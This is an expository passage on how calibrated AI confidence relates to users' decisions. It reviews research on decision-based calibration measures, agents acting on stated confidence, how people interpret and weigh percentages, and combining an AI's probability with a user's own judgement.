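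They also prove that calibrated confidence is enough for users who choose between giving the AI's answer and saying "I don't know" at a fixed penalty. It isn't enough for every user because, as shown earlier, an AI's confidence can be perfectly calibrated even when only 60% of the statements it rates 70% likely to be true are true. A user who should act only on statements that are at least 65% likely to be true would lose by acting on these.

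*U-Calibration* (Kleinberg, Paes Leme and colleagues, 2023) compares following a forecaster with always relying on the base rate. A user's regret is how much more they would have earned by relying on the base rate. The **U-calibration error** is the largest regret of any user whose payoffs stay within fixed limits.

The main example from Kleinberg and colleagues shows that a forecaster can have a better Brier score than the base rate and still lead a user to worse decisions. Half the events happen, and the forecaster always says 0% or 100% and is right 80% of the time. Its Brier score is 0.20, better than the 0.25 from always saying 50%. A user must bet on each event. Betting that it will happen wins 0.9 if it does and loses 0.1 if it doesn't, while betting that it won't loses 0.9 if it does and wins 0.1 if it doesn't. The user should therefore bet that an event will happen whenever its probability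 is above 10%. A user who relies on the base rate always makes that bet and wins 0.4 per event on average. A user who follows the forecaster wins only 0.3, because events given 0% happen 20% of the time, and a forecast of 20% would have led the user to the better bet. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that, for payoffs between −1 and 1, no user's regret can exceed four times the calibration error, so a calibrated forecaster never leaves anyone worse off than the base rate would.

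Hu and Wu (2024), in *Calibration Error for Decision Making*, use a more demanding comparison. They measure how much more a user would have earned if each rating had first been replaced with the share of statements at that rating that were true. The **calibration decision loss** is the largest such improvement for any user with payoffs between 0 and 1, and it is zero only if the AI is calibrated. The U-calibration error can be zero for an uncalibrated AI. Suppose an AI rates half the statements at 25% and half at 75%, and none of the first half are true but all of the second half are. No user does worse with these ratings than with the base rate of 50%, so the U-calibration error is zero. But a user with a threshold of 85% ignores the statements rated at 75%, all of which are true.

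Hu and Wu also give a case in which the ECE makes an AI look worse than it is for a particular user. If 20% of the statements the AI calls 40% likely are true, and 80% of those it calls 60% likely are true, its ECE is 0.2. A user with a threshold of 50% still loses nothing, though one with a threshold of 35% loses by acting on the 40% statements. The calibration decision loss always lies between the square of the ECE and twice the ECE. For the example AI, whose ECE is 0.07, that is between 0.005 and 0.14.

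This measure comes closest to what a user wants to know, but it is hard to estimate for an AI that rarely repeats a probability. In *Testable and Actionable Calibration for Full Swap Regret*, Bairaktari, Hu and colleagues (2026) consider a perfectly calibrated predictor whose probabilities are spread evenly between 1/3 and 2/3. Because no probability repeats, the measured loss is at least 1/9 however large the sample is. They propose that users round the probabilities before acting on them, and that testers measure the loss of users who do.

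### Acting on several statements together

A plan may depend on ten statements, each rated 90% likely to be true. If they are independent, the chance that all ten are true is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. To raise that chance to 90%, each statement would need a probability of almost 99%.

If the ten statements aren't independent, the chance that all of them are true could be anything from 0 to 90%. It is 90% if they are always all true or all false together, and 0 if exactly one of them is false every time. The AI could be perfectly calibrated on the single statements in all these cases, so you can't tell from that calibration how the statements depend on each other. In an example from *Decision Making with Linear Constraints on Probabilities* (2013), an object has a 70% chance of being black and a 60% chance of being a sphere, so the chance that it is a black sphere could be anything from 30% to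 60%.

In *From Predictions to Decisions*, Wen, Osband and colleagues (2021) describe two forecasters who both give a coin a 2/3 chance of landing heads on every toss. One thinks the tosses are independent, and the other thinks the coin either always lands heads or always lands tails. No test of their forecasts for single tosses could tell them apart, but the first would give ten tails in a row a probability of about 1 in 59,000, and the second would give it 1 in 3.

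Dependence between outcomes can also change which choice is better. In another of their examples, a service recommends two films to a viewer who is equally likely to be either of two types, and succeeds if the viewer enjoys at least one. Two films each have a 62% chance of pleasing the viewer. Two others each have only a 50% chance, but each type of viewer is almost certain to enjoy one of them. The first pair fails more than 10% of the time, while the second almost never fails. Similarly, an engineer who has time to test two explanations for a fault may do better to test two rated at 50%, at least one of which must be right, than two rated at 62% that could both be wrong.

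Even when the statements don't form a plan, dependence between them changes the risk. The user with B = 3 and L = 17 who acts on 100 statements rated at 90% expects to gain 100 in total. If the statements are independent, the total will usually be within about 60 of that. If they all rest on one source, so that they are true or false together, the user has a 90% chance of gaining 300 and a 10% chance of losing 1,700. The expected total is still 100, but some users couldn't recover from losing 1,700.

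Users of long AI answers often need several claims to be true at once. In *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations*, Band, Li and colleagues (2024) trained Llama 2 7B, a small open model, to attach a confidence to the claims in a paragraph. They rewarded the model when someone reading the paragraph could give accurate probabilities for the answer to a related question. The model became about as accurate as versions trained only for accuracy, and much better calibrated. But each reward depended on one question, so the training did not directly reward the model for conveying which claims tend to be true or false together. A user who needs several claims to be true at once should ask the AI to rate the combination as a single statement, then apply the threshold to that rating. Testers have to check the calibration of these combined ratings separately.

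### When the AI makes the decision

AI agents increasingly act on their own probabilities, but a good probability doesn't ensure a good decision. In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) told ten models that a right answer earned one point, a wrong one lost between 0.1 and 100 points, and they could abstain. At a penalty of 100, a model should answer only if it is at least 99% confident. The models almost never abstained, even on Humanity's Last Exam, where most of their answers were wrong. Their stated confidence also hardly changed with the penalty, which is how it should be, because the stakes should affect only the decision. The paper, however, describes this as a lack of cost-awareness.

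When the researchers applied the threshold to the models' stated confidence, all ten scored better. For penalties of 10 or more, Gemini 3 Flash's average score, scaled to the size of the penalty, rose from −0.52 to −0.17. Yet all ten were so overconfident that, even with the right rule, they still scored below the zero they would have earned by never answering.

Following a stated threshold may be easier for models than working one out from a penalty. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) told four older models to answer only if their confidence exceeded a stated threshold, and found that the models did use their confidence to decide whether to answer. Strengthening the internal signals of confidence in one of them, Gemma 3 27B, made it abstain less, and weakening them made it abstain more. The two studies used different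 models and questions, though, so they don't settle whether a stated threshold is easier to follow.

Training can strengthen this ability. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* reports on a small model trained to follow a confidence threshold in the prompt. As the threshold rose from 10% to 90%, the share of questions on which the model abstained rose from 19% to 49%, and the accuracy of its answers rose from 68% to 81%. An earlier attempt had failed, apparently because the training method rescaled the rewards and usually hid the difference between a small penalty and a large one. The new model still falls short of the 90% threshold, since only 81% of its answers at that setting are right.

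Agents also have to decide when to gather more information before acting. Ding, Tomlin and Durrett (2026), in *Calibrate-Then-Act*, gave Qwen3-8B a puzzle in which one of three boxes holds a prize and each look inside a box reduces the prize's value. Telling the model the probability for each box raised its average reward from 0.476 to 0.625, close to the reference strategy's 0.649. With reasoning turned off, the probabilities didn't help. The researchers also tested the model on 1,000 factual questions, where it could search before answering in exchange for a lower reward. Giving it a recalibrated version of its own stated confidence raised the average reward only from 0.283 to 0.293, which could be due to chance.

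The 2026 World Cup study shows how differently agents can act on similar forecasts. Before each match, the four AI systems could bet up to $100 of virtual money at a bookmaker's odds. Such odds set the decision threshold. If a $1 bet on an underdog wins $3 or loses $1, the threshold is 25%, so an agent that gives the underdog 30% should bet on it, even though it expects to lose most such bets. Although the systems nearly always forecast the same result, Ding and colleagues found that their betting diverged widely:

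| | Bets | Total staked | Profit | Return | Share of bets against the favourite |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 73 | $1,519 | −$275 | −18% | 58% |
| GPT-5.5 | 55 | $1,471 | +$118 | +8% | 36% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 103 | $8,660 | +$322 | +4% | 14% |
| Grok (Expert Mode) | 104 | $6,305 | +$650 | +10% | 5% |

In the paper's results, Grok made a 33% return on its five bets against the market's favourite, while the other three models lost between 12% and 24% on such bets. This contradicts the paper's statement that all four lost money on them.

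The thresholds for the three possible results of a match added up to about 105%, because the bookmaker keeps a margin. An agent that agreed with the market should therefore not have bet. A bet was worth making only if the agent's estimate was better than the market's, and none of the four agents had a better Brier score than the market. An agent that bets where its probability is furthest above the market's will tend to choose outcomes it has overestimated, which probably explains part of Claude's loss.

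Grok's profit is weak evidence of better judgement. It bet on every match. Its bet sizes closely followed its confidence but had little to do with how far its probability exceeded the market's. It mostly backed favourites in a tournament where favourites won more often than their odds implied. Betting $100 on the favourite in every match would have won $1,041, more than any of the four systems made.

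## How people read and weigh a stated percentage

The threshold rule tells a user how to act on a calibrated 70%. It works only if the user understands that about seven in ten statements rated 70% are true and weighs the 70% accordingly when deciding. Experiments on weather forecasts and on AI suggest that many people do neither.

### What "a 30% chance of rain" means to people

American newspapers and broadcasters began giving the chance of rain as a percentage in 1965. In *A 30% Chance of Rain Tomorrow*, Gigerenzer, Hertwig and colleagues (2005) asked 750 people in five cities what such a forecast means and offered three answers: it will rain on 30% of the days like tomorrow, for 30% of the time, or in 30% of the region. Meteorologists mean the first. About two-thirds of the New Yorkers chose it, but only a fifth to a third of the people in Amsterdam, Berlin, Milan and Athens did. The most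 common answer in those four cities was "30% of the time".

Someone who thinks the percentage refers to time or area believes that rain is certain and is unsure only about when or where it will fall. Several people in New York and Berlin thought a 30% chance of rain meant that three out of ten meteorologists expected it, and one woman in Berlin said it meant that 30 of every 100 clouds would be black.

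These misreadings hardly affected what people said they would do. On average, those who chose the meteorologists' meaning would take an umbrella on an hour's errand once the chance of rain reached 56%, compared with 54% for those who thought the percentage referred to time and 51% for those who thought it referred to area. A misreading can do more harm when the stakes are higher. Gigerenzer and his colleagues describe a psychiatrist who told patients that Prozac, an antidepressant, carried a 30–50% chance of a sexual problem. He meant that three to five of every ten patients would have one, but many thought that something would go wrong in 30–50% of their own sexual encounters.

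The surveys may exaggerate the confusion. *Not as gloomy as we thought* (2018) found that people considered "30% of the days like tomorrow" the hardest to understand of five possible meanings, which could put them off choosing it. The researchers replaced it with "30% of the ensemble of tomorrow's forecasts", which refers to the computer simulations behind a forecast. Among Americans who chose one of the listed meanings, 67% picked the correct one, compared with 53% in an earlier survey with the old wording. Some of them may have picked it for the wrong reason, since 29% of the people in a pilot study thought the new phrase referred to a number of forecasters. There is better evidence of understanding in the answers to a separate question, where 73% recognised that the forecast left it uncertain whether it would rain at all.

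Gigerenzer and his colleagues recommend always saying which class of events a percentage refers to. For an AI, that could be a line such as "Of every ten statements this AI rates at 70%, about seven are true." They expect this to be an easy way to reduce misunderstanding, but *Not as gloomy as we thought* reports that earlier attempts to explain the class brought slight improvements at best. The line is short and worth including, but developers shouldn't assume it solves the problem. A literature review by the Met Office (2023), Britain's weather service, notes that the wording "30% probability" puts off some people who are comfortable with "30% chance". It also concludes that most people make better decisions when given probabilities, even though not everyone fully understands them.

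### What people take an AI's confidence to mean

People can misread an AI's percentage in more ways than a weather forecast's, because they also have ideas about how the AI produced it. For *When Should I Trust This?* (2026), Warren, Eser and colleagues interviewed eight American users of AI chatbots. Some took a confidence percentage to be the chance that the answer was right. Others took it to be the share of the answer that was right, or the share that came from the source the AI cited. One thought high confidence meant the AI had already double-checked, so she wouldn't need to. Several switched between meanings during one interview.

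Eight interviews are too few to show how common each reading is, but the readings lead to different behaviour. A user who thinks "85%" means "already checked" has no reason to check again, while one who reads it as a 15% chance of error may have good reason to. Someone who thinks "70%" means that 70% of an answer is right may expect the main point to be correct and a few details to be wrong. But a single true-or-false statement can't be 70% right, and if it is false, there may be nothing in it worth keeping.

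Warren and her colleagues then ran an experiment with 5,151 American adults who used generative AI at least monthly. Each person saw one screenshot of a chatbot answering a question about caring for a snake plant, the acceleration of a block, or the dose of labetalol, a drug for high blood pressure. Half of the answers were deliberately wrong. The wrong medical answer, for example, gave a starting dose five times too high. About 4,100 participants also saw a sign of the chatbot's confidence, such as a label reading "high" or "low", a percentage (85% or 30%), or a cautious or confident phrase.

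People rated the accuracy of answers on a scale from 1 (completely inaccurate) to 5 (completely accurate). Answers marked with low confidence averaged 3.62 and answers marked with high confidence averaged 3.77, a gap of about a sixth of the typical spread between one person's rating and another's. Percentages did not produce a detectably larger gap than labels or phrases, even though the percentages used for low and high confidence, 30% and 85%, are far apart.

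This result doesn't establish that people ignore confidence, because each participant saw only one answer and couldn't compare a "30%" with an "85%" from the same chatbot. Participants could also judge the answers for themselves, though this didn't help them much. The average ratings of right and wrong answers differed by 0.15 points, the same as the difference made by the confidence marking. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) found a similarly modest effect on people's confidence in their own decisions, which averaged about 5.6 out of 7 when the AI's certainty was low and 5.9 when it was high.

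Percentages also produced the lowest initial trust of all the designs in Warren's experiment, significantly lower than plain "high" and "low" labels, even though most interviewees had said they preferred percentages. The design no longer affected trust once participants learned whether the answer was right. Trust then rose by about half a point if the answer was right and fell by 1.4 points if it was wrong.

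People who had seen a high-confidence marking lost more trust on average than those who had seen a low one (0.57 points against 0.41). Warren and her colleagues suggest that cautious markings may therefore be preferable. But people tended to think better of the high-confidence answers to begin with, so they had more trust to lose. Deliberately underconfident markings also lead users to pass up statements worth acting on.

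### How much weight a percentage gets

Even people who know exactly what 70% means may not give it the weight of 70% when they make a choice. Prospect theory, which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979, describes how people choose between risky options. One part of it is a weighting function, which turns a stated probability p into the weight that people give it:

w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ).

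γ (gamma) sets how strongly the function bends. If γ is 1, people weigh every probability at face value. Nizri and colleagues use 0.71, which other researchers had fitted to Americans' answers in an international survey. For a stated 70%, 0.7^0.71 is 0.776 and 0.3^0.71 is 0.425. Their sum is 1.201, and raising it to the power 1/0.71 gives 1.295. The weight is 0.776/1.295, or 60%.

| Stated probability | Weighed like | What Nizri's correction would display instead |
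|---|---|---|
| 10% | 17% | 5% |
| 30% | 33% | 26% |
| 50% | 46% | 56% |
| 70% | 60% | 85% |
| 90% | 79% | 99.8% |

When people make choices, they give small probabilities too much weight and large ones too little. A 70% chance gets a weight of 60%, and a 30% chance gets 33%. These weights describe choices, so someone who reads "70%" doesn't necessarily believe the chance is 60%. Acting on a statement that is 70% likely to be true usually involves a 70% chance of a gain and a 30% chance of a loss. If gains and losses follow the same curve, the person acts as if the chance of truth were 60/(60 + 33), or about 65%.

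By the same calculation, people treat a stated 90% like 83%. The earlier user with the 85% threshold should act on a calibrated 90%, but with these weights would do nothing.

These figures are averages from hypothetical gambles with stated odds. Someone reading an AI's stated probability also has to decide whether to believe it, and the function doesn't account for that.

### Calibrating the AI without changing what people do

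Nizri and his colleagues tested whether recalibrating an AI changes what people do. They used the rain and loan models described earlier, for which isotonic regression had cut the expected calibration error (ECE) about tenfold.

In the rain task, 150 people imagined planning an outdoor activity. They saw the chance of rain on 20 days, rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to cancel, and then found out whether it had rained. In the loan task, 175 people played loan officers. They read about each of 20 borrowers, rated how likely they were to approve the loan, saw the AI's prediction, and could change their rating before learning whether the borrower had repaid. They could win or lose up to 10 cents on each rating. After every case, people in both tasks rated how much they trusted the AI.

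The researchers assigned people to one of five versions of the AI. One displayed the original probabilities and another the recalibrated ones. Two more displayed these same probabilities with a correction meant to offset the weighting function, shown in the last column of the table. For example, if people weigh a displayed 85% roughly like 70%, the AI displays 85% whenever it means 70%. The fifth version displayed similar numbers, but the outcomes were chosen at random, so its predictions were useless.

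People trusted the random version least, and trust did not differ significantly between the other versions. Recalibration also made almost no difference to how closely people's ratings correlated with the AI's numbers. The correlation was marginally higher for rain and slightly lower for loans. Adding the prospect theory correction to the recalibrated numbers significantly raised the correlation in both tasks compared with recalibration alone. Nizri and his colleagues conclude that calibration isn't enough and that the correction is crucial.

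The results support that conclusion only if a higher correlation means better decisions, which isn't always true. Suppose someone's readiness to cancel a picnic rises in exact proportion to the displayed chance of rain. The correlation is 1 whether the numbers are calibrated or all ten points too high, but in the second case the person cancels too readily. The correlation therefore can't detect the main benefit of calibration, which is that people who respond to the number in the same way get better results.

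Scoring users by the correlation between the stated probabilities and their actions can even penalise good decisions. If the probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 100%, a user with a threshold of 85% should always act above it and never below it, but the correlation between the probabilities and these ideal actions is only 0.62. A user who always acted in proportion to the probability would get a higher score even though they would earn less.

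The correction may also raise the correlation by pushing the displayed numbers towards 0 and 100%. Suppose people's ratings equal the displayed number plus random variation of about 20 points. If the spread of the displayed numbers grows from 25 points to 33, the correlation rises from 0.78 to 0.86, even though people respond in the same way. Nizri and his colleagues point out that the random version had the same kind of numbers and a lower correlation, so the numbers alone can't explain the result. But people who used the random version saw after each case that its predictions were poor, and that alone could have led them to stop following it.

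The money that people earned in the loan task would have been a better measure, because comparing it between versions would have shown whether recalibration or the further correction led to better lending. But the paper reports only the average bonus for all participants, $0.31 out of a possible $2. The experiment found that people follow calibrated and uncalibrated numbers about equally closely, which is a reason to calibrate the numbers.

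### Learning what an AI's numbers are worth

People can learn to correct an AI's percentages for themselves if they see enough outcomes. Li and Steyvers (2026), in *Learning to Trust*, showed 200 people a one-second animation of coloured dots, followed by an AI's verdict on which colour had the most dots and its confidence to the nearest 10%. People then judged whether the AI was right, found out at once, and earned a cent for each correct judgement. The colours had equal numbers of dots, so the only useful information was the AI's confidence. The AI was right half the time. Each person made 50 judgements with one of four kinds of AI.

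| AI's confidence | Correct judgements, trials 1–10 | Correct judgements, trials 41–50 |
|---|---|---|
| "Standard" | 62% | 86% |
| Overconfident | 55% | 87% |
| Underconfident | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed (higher when wrong) | 42% | 69% |

The people with the overconfident AI began close to chance and ended up doing as well as those with the standard one. Among people given the reversed scale, 44% never learned to use it, while fewer than 15% failed to learn in each of the other groups.

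Li and Steyvers describe the learning with a formula that has the same form as Platt scaling:

log-odds that the AI is right, as the person sees it = b + w × log-odds of the AI's stated confidence.

Here b is the person's general trust in the AI and w is how strongly they respond to its confidence. After each trial, the model adjusts both values in proportion to the difference between the outcome and what the person expected. If the AI was 90% confident and wrong, for instance, both fall. With the overconfident AI, b fell from 0.62 to −1.9 over the 50 trials. In effect, people were learning to recalibrate the AI's stated confidence.

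The AI in this experiment was unusually easy to learn from, and even the "standard" version wasn't calibrated. Given how Li and Steyvers generated its confidence, its answers were right about 96% of the time at 60% confidence and about 4% of the time at 40%. The overconfident AI was right about 26% of the time at 70% confidence and 95% of the time at 80%. People therefore only had to find a cut-off above which the AI was nearly always right, rather than learn how often a 70% claim is true. None of the groups shows how people treat an AI whose 70% claims are true 70% of the time.

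A real AI's calibration is harder to learn. If only 80% of the statements it rates 90% likely are true, a user who checked 60 of them would have a margin of error of about ten points either way and could barely distinguish that rate from 90%. Most users will never check 60 statements at one rating. Someone who asks a chatbot about a medieval treaty may find out only later whether the answer was right, or may never find out. Li and Steyvers acknowledge that learning would probably be harder if feedback were late or missing. They also tested only a single session, so it is unclear whether what people learned would last until the next day, let alone still apply after an update to the AI.

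### Saying it in words

Chatbots usually express doubt in words, if they express it at all. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) tested how well this works with answers from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o, which newer models have since replaced. People read a model's answer and explanation, then estimated the chance that the answer was right without seeing the model's own probability for it.

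People could hardly tell the models' right answers from their wrong ones by reading the models' ordinary explanations. Their estimates had an AUROC of about 0.59 to 0.60, where 0.5 is guessing. The models' own probabilities scored 0.75 to 0.78, so they contained useful information about accuracy that the explanations didn't convey. People also thought the answers were more reliable than they were.

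In a second experiment, the researchers had the models begin with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure", and varied the length of the explanation. People's confidence clearly rose with each step from "not sure" to "sure". Longer explanations also raised confidence, but people who read them were no better at telling right answers from wrong ones than people who read only the answer and the opening phrase. A long explanation can therefore offset some of the effect of "I am not sure".

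The researchers then simulated a chatbot whose wording always matches the model's own probability by keeping only the cases in which the two happened to match. In those cases, people's estimates were better calibrated and better separated right answers from wrong ones. The researchers did not test such a chatbot directly, but the same people had read both matching and non-matching answers, so the simulation is a reasonable guide.

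But people's own answers did not improve. Most of them knew too little about the subjects to find a better answer when the model was unsure. When they overruled the model, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions. This problem is smaller for true-or-false statements, because someone who learns that "true" is probably wrong also learns that "false" is probably right. Someone who learns that one of four options is probably wrong still has to choose among the other three.

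People also disagree about what words like "probably" mean. If one reader takes it as 60% and another as 85%, no threshold for using the word can suit both. In *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration*, Yeh, Dong and colleagues (2026) therefore treat a phrase as a spread of probabilities, with an average and a measure of how much readers agree. They put many hedging phrases into sample sentences, collected ratings of how confident the sentences sounded, and stored the spread of ratings for each phrase. To correct an answer, their system recalibrates the answer's average confidence with Platt scaling, looks up the phrases whose spread is closest to the result, and has a language model rewrite the answer with them.

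Yeh and colleagues report that this reduced calibration error by up to 58% on familiar kinds of question. But language models rated the phrases in place of human readers, so the method still needs to be tested with people. A simpler approach is to put the number beside the words, as in "probably true (70%)". Readers can then take in the words easily and use the number if they need to compare the claim with a threshold.

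### Bending the number to suit the reader

If people give a stated 70% too little weight, a developer could correct for this by displaying a higher number. Nizri and his colleagues propose this. *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration* (Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou, 2022) provides the best evidence for it, because the study measured whether people's final answers were right.

The participants estimated when paintings were made, recognised American cities from photographs, spotted sarcasm in online comments and guessed people's income from census data. They answered each question, saw advice with a confidence attached, and could then change their answer. In place of an AI, the researchers used the average answer of an earlier group of people as the advice. It was roughly calibrated, with an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.074.

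The researchers used these data to train a model of how people respond to advice. People had changed their answer only about half the time. The researchers then searched for the display that would make people's final answers most accurate. The display kept the advice's verdict but changed the log-odds of its confidence from A to αA + β, where α and β were each at least zero. This made β the lowest log-odds the display could show. If α and β are both 1, for example, the display never shows a confidence below 73%, and a calibrated 55% appears as 77%. The best display had a large β, so even weak advice looked fairly confident.

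New participants who saw the exaggerated confidence did better on nearly all the tasks than those who saw the original. When the researchers repeated two of the tasks in Britain, final accuracy was 8.5 percentage points higher for paintings and 1.7 higher for cities. People had been using the advice too little, so anything that made them follow it more was likely to help. In the original data, they dated 64% of the paintings correctly by themselves and 76% after seeing advice that was right 90% of the time.

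That explanation also limits where the result applies. The gains were largest where the advice was most accurate, and in all four tasks the advice was more accurate than the people receiving it. If an AI were less accurate than the specialist consulting it, the same exaggeration could lead the specialist to give up correct answers.

A display like this also misleads people. Vodrahalli and his colleagues concede this and say their method is not suitable for practical use. Displaying 85% for a statement that is 70% likely to be true can give readers a more accurate impression than displaying 70%, but only if they discount the number by the expected amount. A user who needs at least 80% confidence to act, and who takes the displayed 85% at face value, will act on statements that are only 70% likely to be true and will lose on average.

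People who see outcomes may also learn to discount an exaggerated display, as Li and Steyvers's participants learned to discount an overconfident AI within 50 trials. The developer would then have to exaggerate more to get the same effect. Nizri's correction raised the correlation even though people saw every outcome, but they saw only 20. Vodrahalli's participants received no feedback on individual questions, and the researchers say they did not study whether people would adapt. If people never see outcomes, the exaggeration may keep working, but the people relying on it can't discover that the numbers are wrong.

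No single distortion suits everyone, either. Nizri's correction assumes that people give too little weight to a stated 70%, but people in Li and Steyvers's experiment seem to have started with the opposite tendency. In their model, a newcomer with average starting values who saw 70% thought the AI had about a 77% chance of being right. Displaying 85% to such a person would make the error worse. Another program that reads the number will treat it as the actual probability, and so may a colleague who finds it quoted in a report.

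The corrected numbers can also be inconsistent. A statement with a calibrated 70% chance of being true would appear as 85% likely to be true or, if the display were worded that way, 26% likely to be false, and the two add up to 111%. Nizri's formula is an approximation with an average error of about one percentage point, but it is less accurate near the top of the scale, where it gives slightly more than 100% for calibrated probabilities above about 91%. A screen would have to show these as "100%", even though up to 9% of such statements are false.

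Without changing the number, a developer can help users who underweight probabilities. If a user has said what they stand to gain and lose, the software can use this to set a threshold for acting and display it with the calibrated probability: "70% likely to be true; you need 85% to act on this." The user doesn't have to judge by feel whether 70% is enough, and the percentage still means the same thing to other readers.

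## Combining the AI's probability with one's own judgement

Someone who knows nothing else about a statement can do no better than compare a calibrated 70% with their threshold. But most people who consult an AI know something else. A pharmacist who reads a claim about a dose may remember that the guideline changed last month, too recently for the AI to have learned of it. She would do best to use both her doubt and the AI's probability. However, even if 70% of all the statements the AI rates at 70% are true, the share may be very different among those she doubts.

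If the AI and the user have separate evidence, and both are calibrated, their odds multiply:

odds of truth = AI's odds × user's odds / odds at the base rate.

Suppose half of all statements are true. The AI rates one at 80% (odds of 4 to 1), and the user rated it at 40% (2 to 3) before seeing the AI's answer. If the two ratings rest on separate evidence, the user can multiply their odds to get 4 × 2/3, or 2.67 to 1, which is 73%. Two such ratings of 80% would combine to 16 to 1, or 94%. But if the AI and the user both learned the claim from the same encyclopaedia, the second 80% adds nothing, and the chance is still 80%. The two numbers don't show how much evidence the AI and the user share, so the user can rarely multiply the odds with confidence.

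### A higher number with a lower chance of truth

Suppose the AI rates 100 statements at 60% and 100 at 80%, and the pharmacist decides which ones she doubts before she sees the ratings.

| | AI says 60% | AI says 80% |
|---|---|---|
| She doubts it | 30 of 50 true (60%) | 4 of 20 true (20%) |
| She believes it | 30 of 50 true (60%) | 76 of 80 true (95%) |
| All | 60 of 100 true | 80 of 100 true |

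The AI is perfectly calibrated. The pharmacist's judgement is good too, since 82% of the statements she believes turn out to be true, compared with only 49% of those she doubts. Yet among the statements she doubts, those the AI rates at 80% are much less likely to be true than those it rates at 60%. This could easily happen. Her doubts about statements rated at 60% are vague and turn out to be unrelated to whether the statements are true. She seldom doubts a statement rated at 80%, and when she does, it is usually because she knows about a recent change.

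Suppose she gains 1 by acting on a true statement and loses 1 by acting on a false one, so her threshold is 50%. Her best policy is to act on everything except the 20 doubted statements rated at 80%, which earns 92. But this means following her doubt when the AI is fairly sure and ignoring it when the AI is less sure. If she trusts higher numbers at least as much as lower ones, she can earn at most 82, by acting only on what she already believed. Acting on all 200 statements would earn 80.

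### The theorem

Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez prove that better calibration can't always solve this problem. Let h be the user's own probability, b the AI's, and π(h, b) the chance that the user acts. A policy is **monotone** if

π(h, b) ≤ π(h′, b′) whenever h ≤ h′ and b ≤ b′.

In words, a user who would act at one pair of numbers would also act if both numbers were higher. The 2023 theorem states that there are infinitely many situations in which P(true | b) = b for every b, and in which statements the user is surer of are more often true, but

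average result of π < average result of π*, for every monotone π,

where π* is the best policy that uses both numbers. It holds for any stakes that favour the right decision over the wrong one.

The proof requires only one pair of cases in the wrong order, one above the decision threshold and one below it. In the pharmacist's example, the pair consists of the doubted statements that the AI rated 60% and those it rated 80%. The paper's smallest example reverses the pattern. The AI gives two groups of cases the same rating, but the group the person is surer about is less likely to be true.

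The theorem shows that such situations exist, not that they are common. It applies even to an AI whose rating is the exact probability that the statement is true given all the AI's information. A developer can't remove the problem by making better use of that information, because the user has information that the AI lacks.

### Human alignment

Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez call the missing property **human alignment**, which here has nothing to do with an AI's goals. The AI's confidence is perfectly aligned with the user's if

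P(true | h, b) ≤ P(true | h′, b′) whenever h ≤ h′ and b ≤ b′.

The chance of truth then never falls when both numbers rise, and some monotone policy is as good as any other policy.

If alignment is imperfect, let α be the largest fall that occurs. (The full definition also lets a tester set aside a share α/2 of the cases at each level of the user's confidence.) With B and L as the user's gain and loss, the best monotone policy loses at most

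α × (B + 1.5L)

per decision compared with the best policy of all. Most of this comes from the earlier rule that a wrong choice costs B + L times the distance from the real share to the threshold. With falls no larger than α, a suitable monotone policy acts wrongly only on cases within α of the threshold, which costs at most α(B + L). The cases set aside can add another αL/2. In the pharmacist's example α is 0.4, so the limit is 0.4 × 2.5 = 1 per statement. Her actual loss is 10 over 200 statements, or 0.05, so the bound is a guarantee and not a useful estimate.

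Multicalibration, or calibrating within many groups at once, is enough to produce alignment if the groups are the levels of the user's own confidence. If the AI is calibrated at every level, then P(true | h, b) = b whatever h is, where h is the user's confidence and b is the AI's probability. So when b ≤ b′, statements rated b can't be more likely to be true than statements rated b′. If the ratings are off by up to α/2 at each level, the chance of truth at the lower rating can exceed the chance at the higher one by at most α.

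In the example, the AI would first ask the pharmacist for her view. It would then change its 80% to 20% for statements she doubts and to 95% for statements she believes, and leave the 60% ratings alone. She could apply her threshold to the new numbers and earn the full 92. Her confidence levels don't overlap, so a tester can run histogram binning separately for each one, provided there are enough labelled statements at every level. Alignment alone requires less, since an AI whose ratings are all ten points too high can still be perfectly aligned.

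The 2023 paper also looked for the effect in 15,063 judgements by 471 Americans on the four tasks that Vodrahalli and his colleagues used. People shifted their confidence more when the advice was more confident, as a monotone policy requires. Their judgements with the advice discriminated better than the advice alone on only one task, recognising cities, where alignment was closest. That fits the theory, but the other tasks fit it less well. People almost matched the advice on guessing incomes, where alignment was worst (an AUROC of 0.799 against 0.800), but fell well short of it on dating paintings, where alignment was much better (0.820 against 0.867).

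### The card game

Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2025) tested alignment directly with a card game in *Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making*. They recruited 703 people, 302 of whom only supplied data for correcting the AI's numbers. In each of 24 rounds, a player saw 21 cards from a pile of 65, guessed whether a card picked at random from the pile was red or black, and stated how confident they were that it was red. The player then saw the AI's confidence and could change both answers. Players earned £0.12 for each point they won.

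The AI was calibrated by design. When it gave 62%, for instance, the pile of 65 cards was equally likely to have more than 40 red cards or fewer by the same number, so it had 40 on average. The researchers varied alignment through the cards they showed players. One group saw a fair sample. A second saw a sample that exaggerated how the pile differed from the AI's number, with extra red cards if the pile was redder than that number implied. A third saw a misleading sample, with extra black cards in that case. A fourth saw the same misleading samples as the third, but the AI's numbers were corrected for each level of the players' confidence.

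| Cards shown | Largest fall in the chance of red as both confidences rose |
|---|---|
| Fair sample | 0.06 |
| Exaggerated sample | 0.10 |
| Misleading sample | 0.20 |
| Misleading sample, corrected AI | 0.12 |

The researchers counted a guess as optimal if it named the pile's majority colour. When a player's first guess was not optimal, the final guess was optimal more often in the fair and exaggerated groups than in the misleading group, by at least 0.15. Differences in calibration can't explain this, because the AI's measured ECE was lowest in the misleading group. Correcting the AI's numbers raised the rate of optimal final guesses by only 0.02. The evidence for that gain was strong when the first guess was optimal but weak when it was not.

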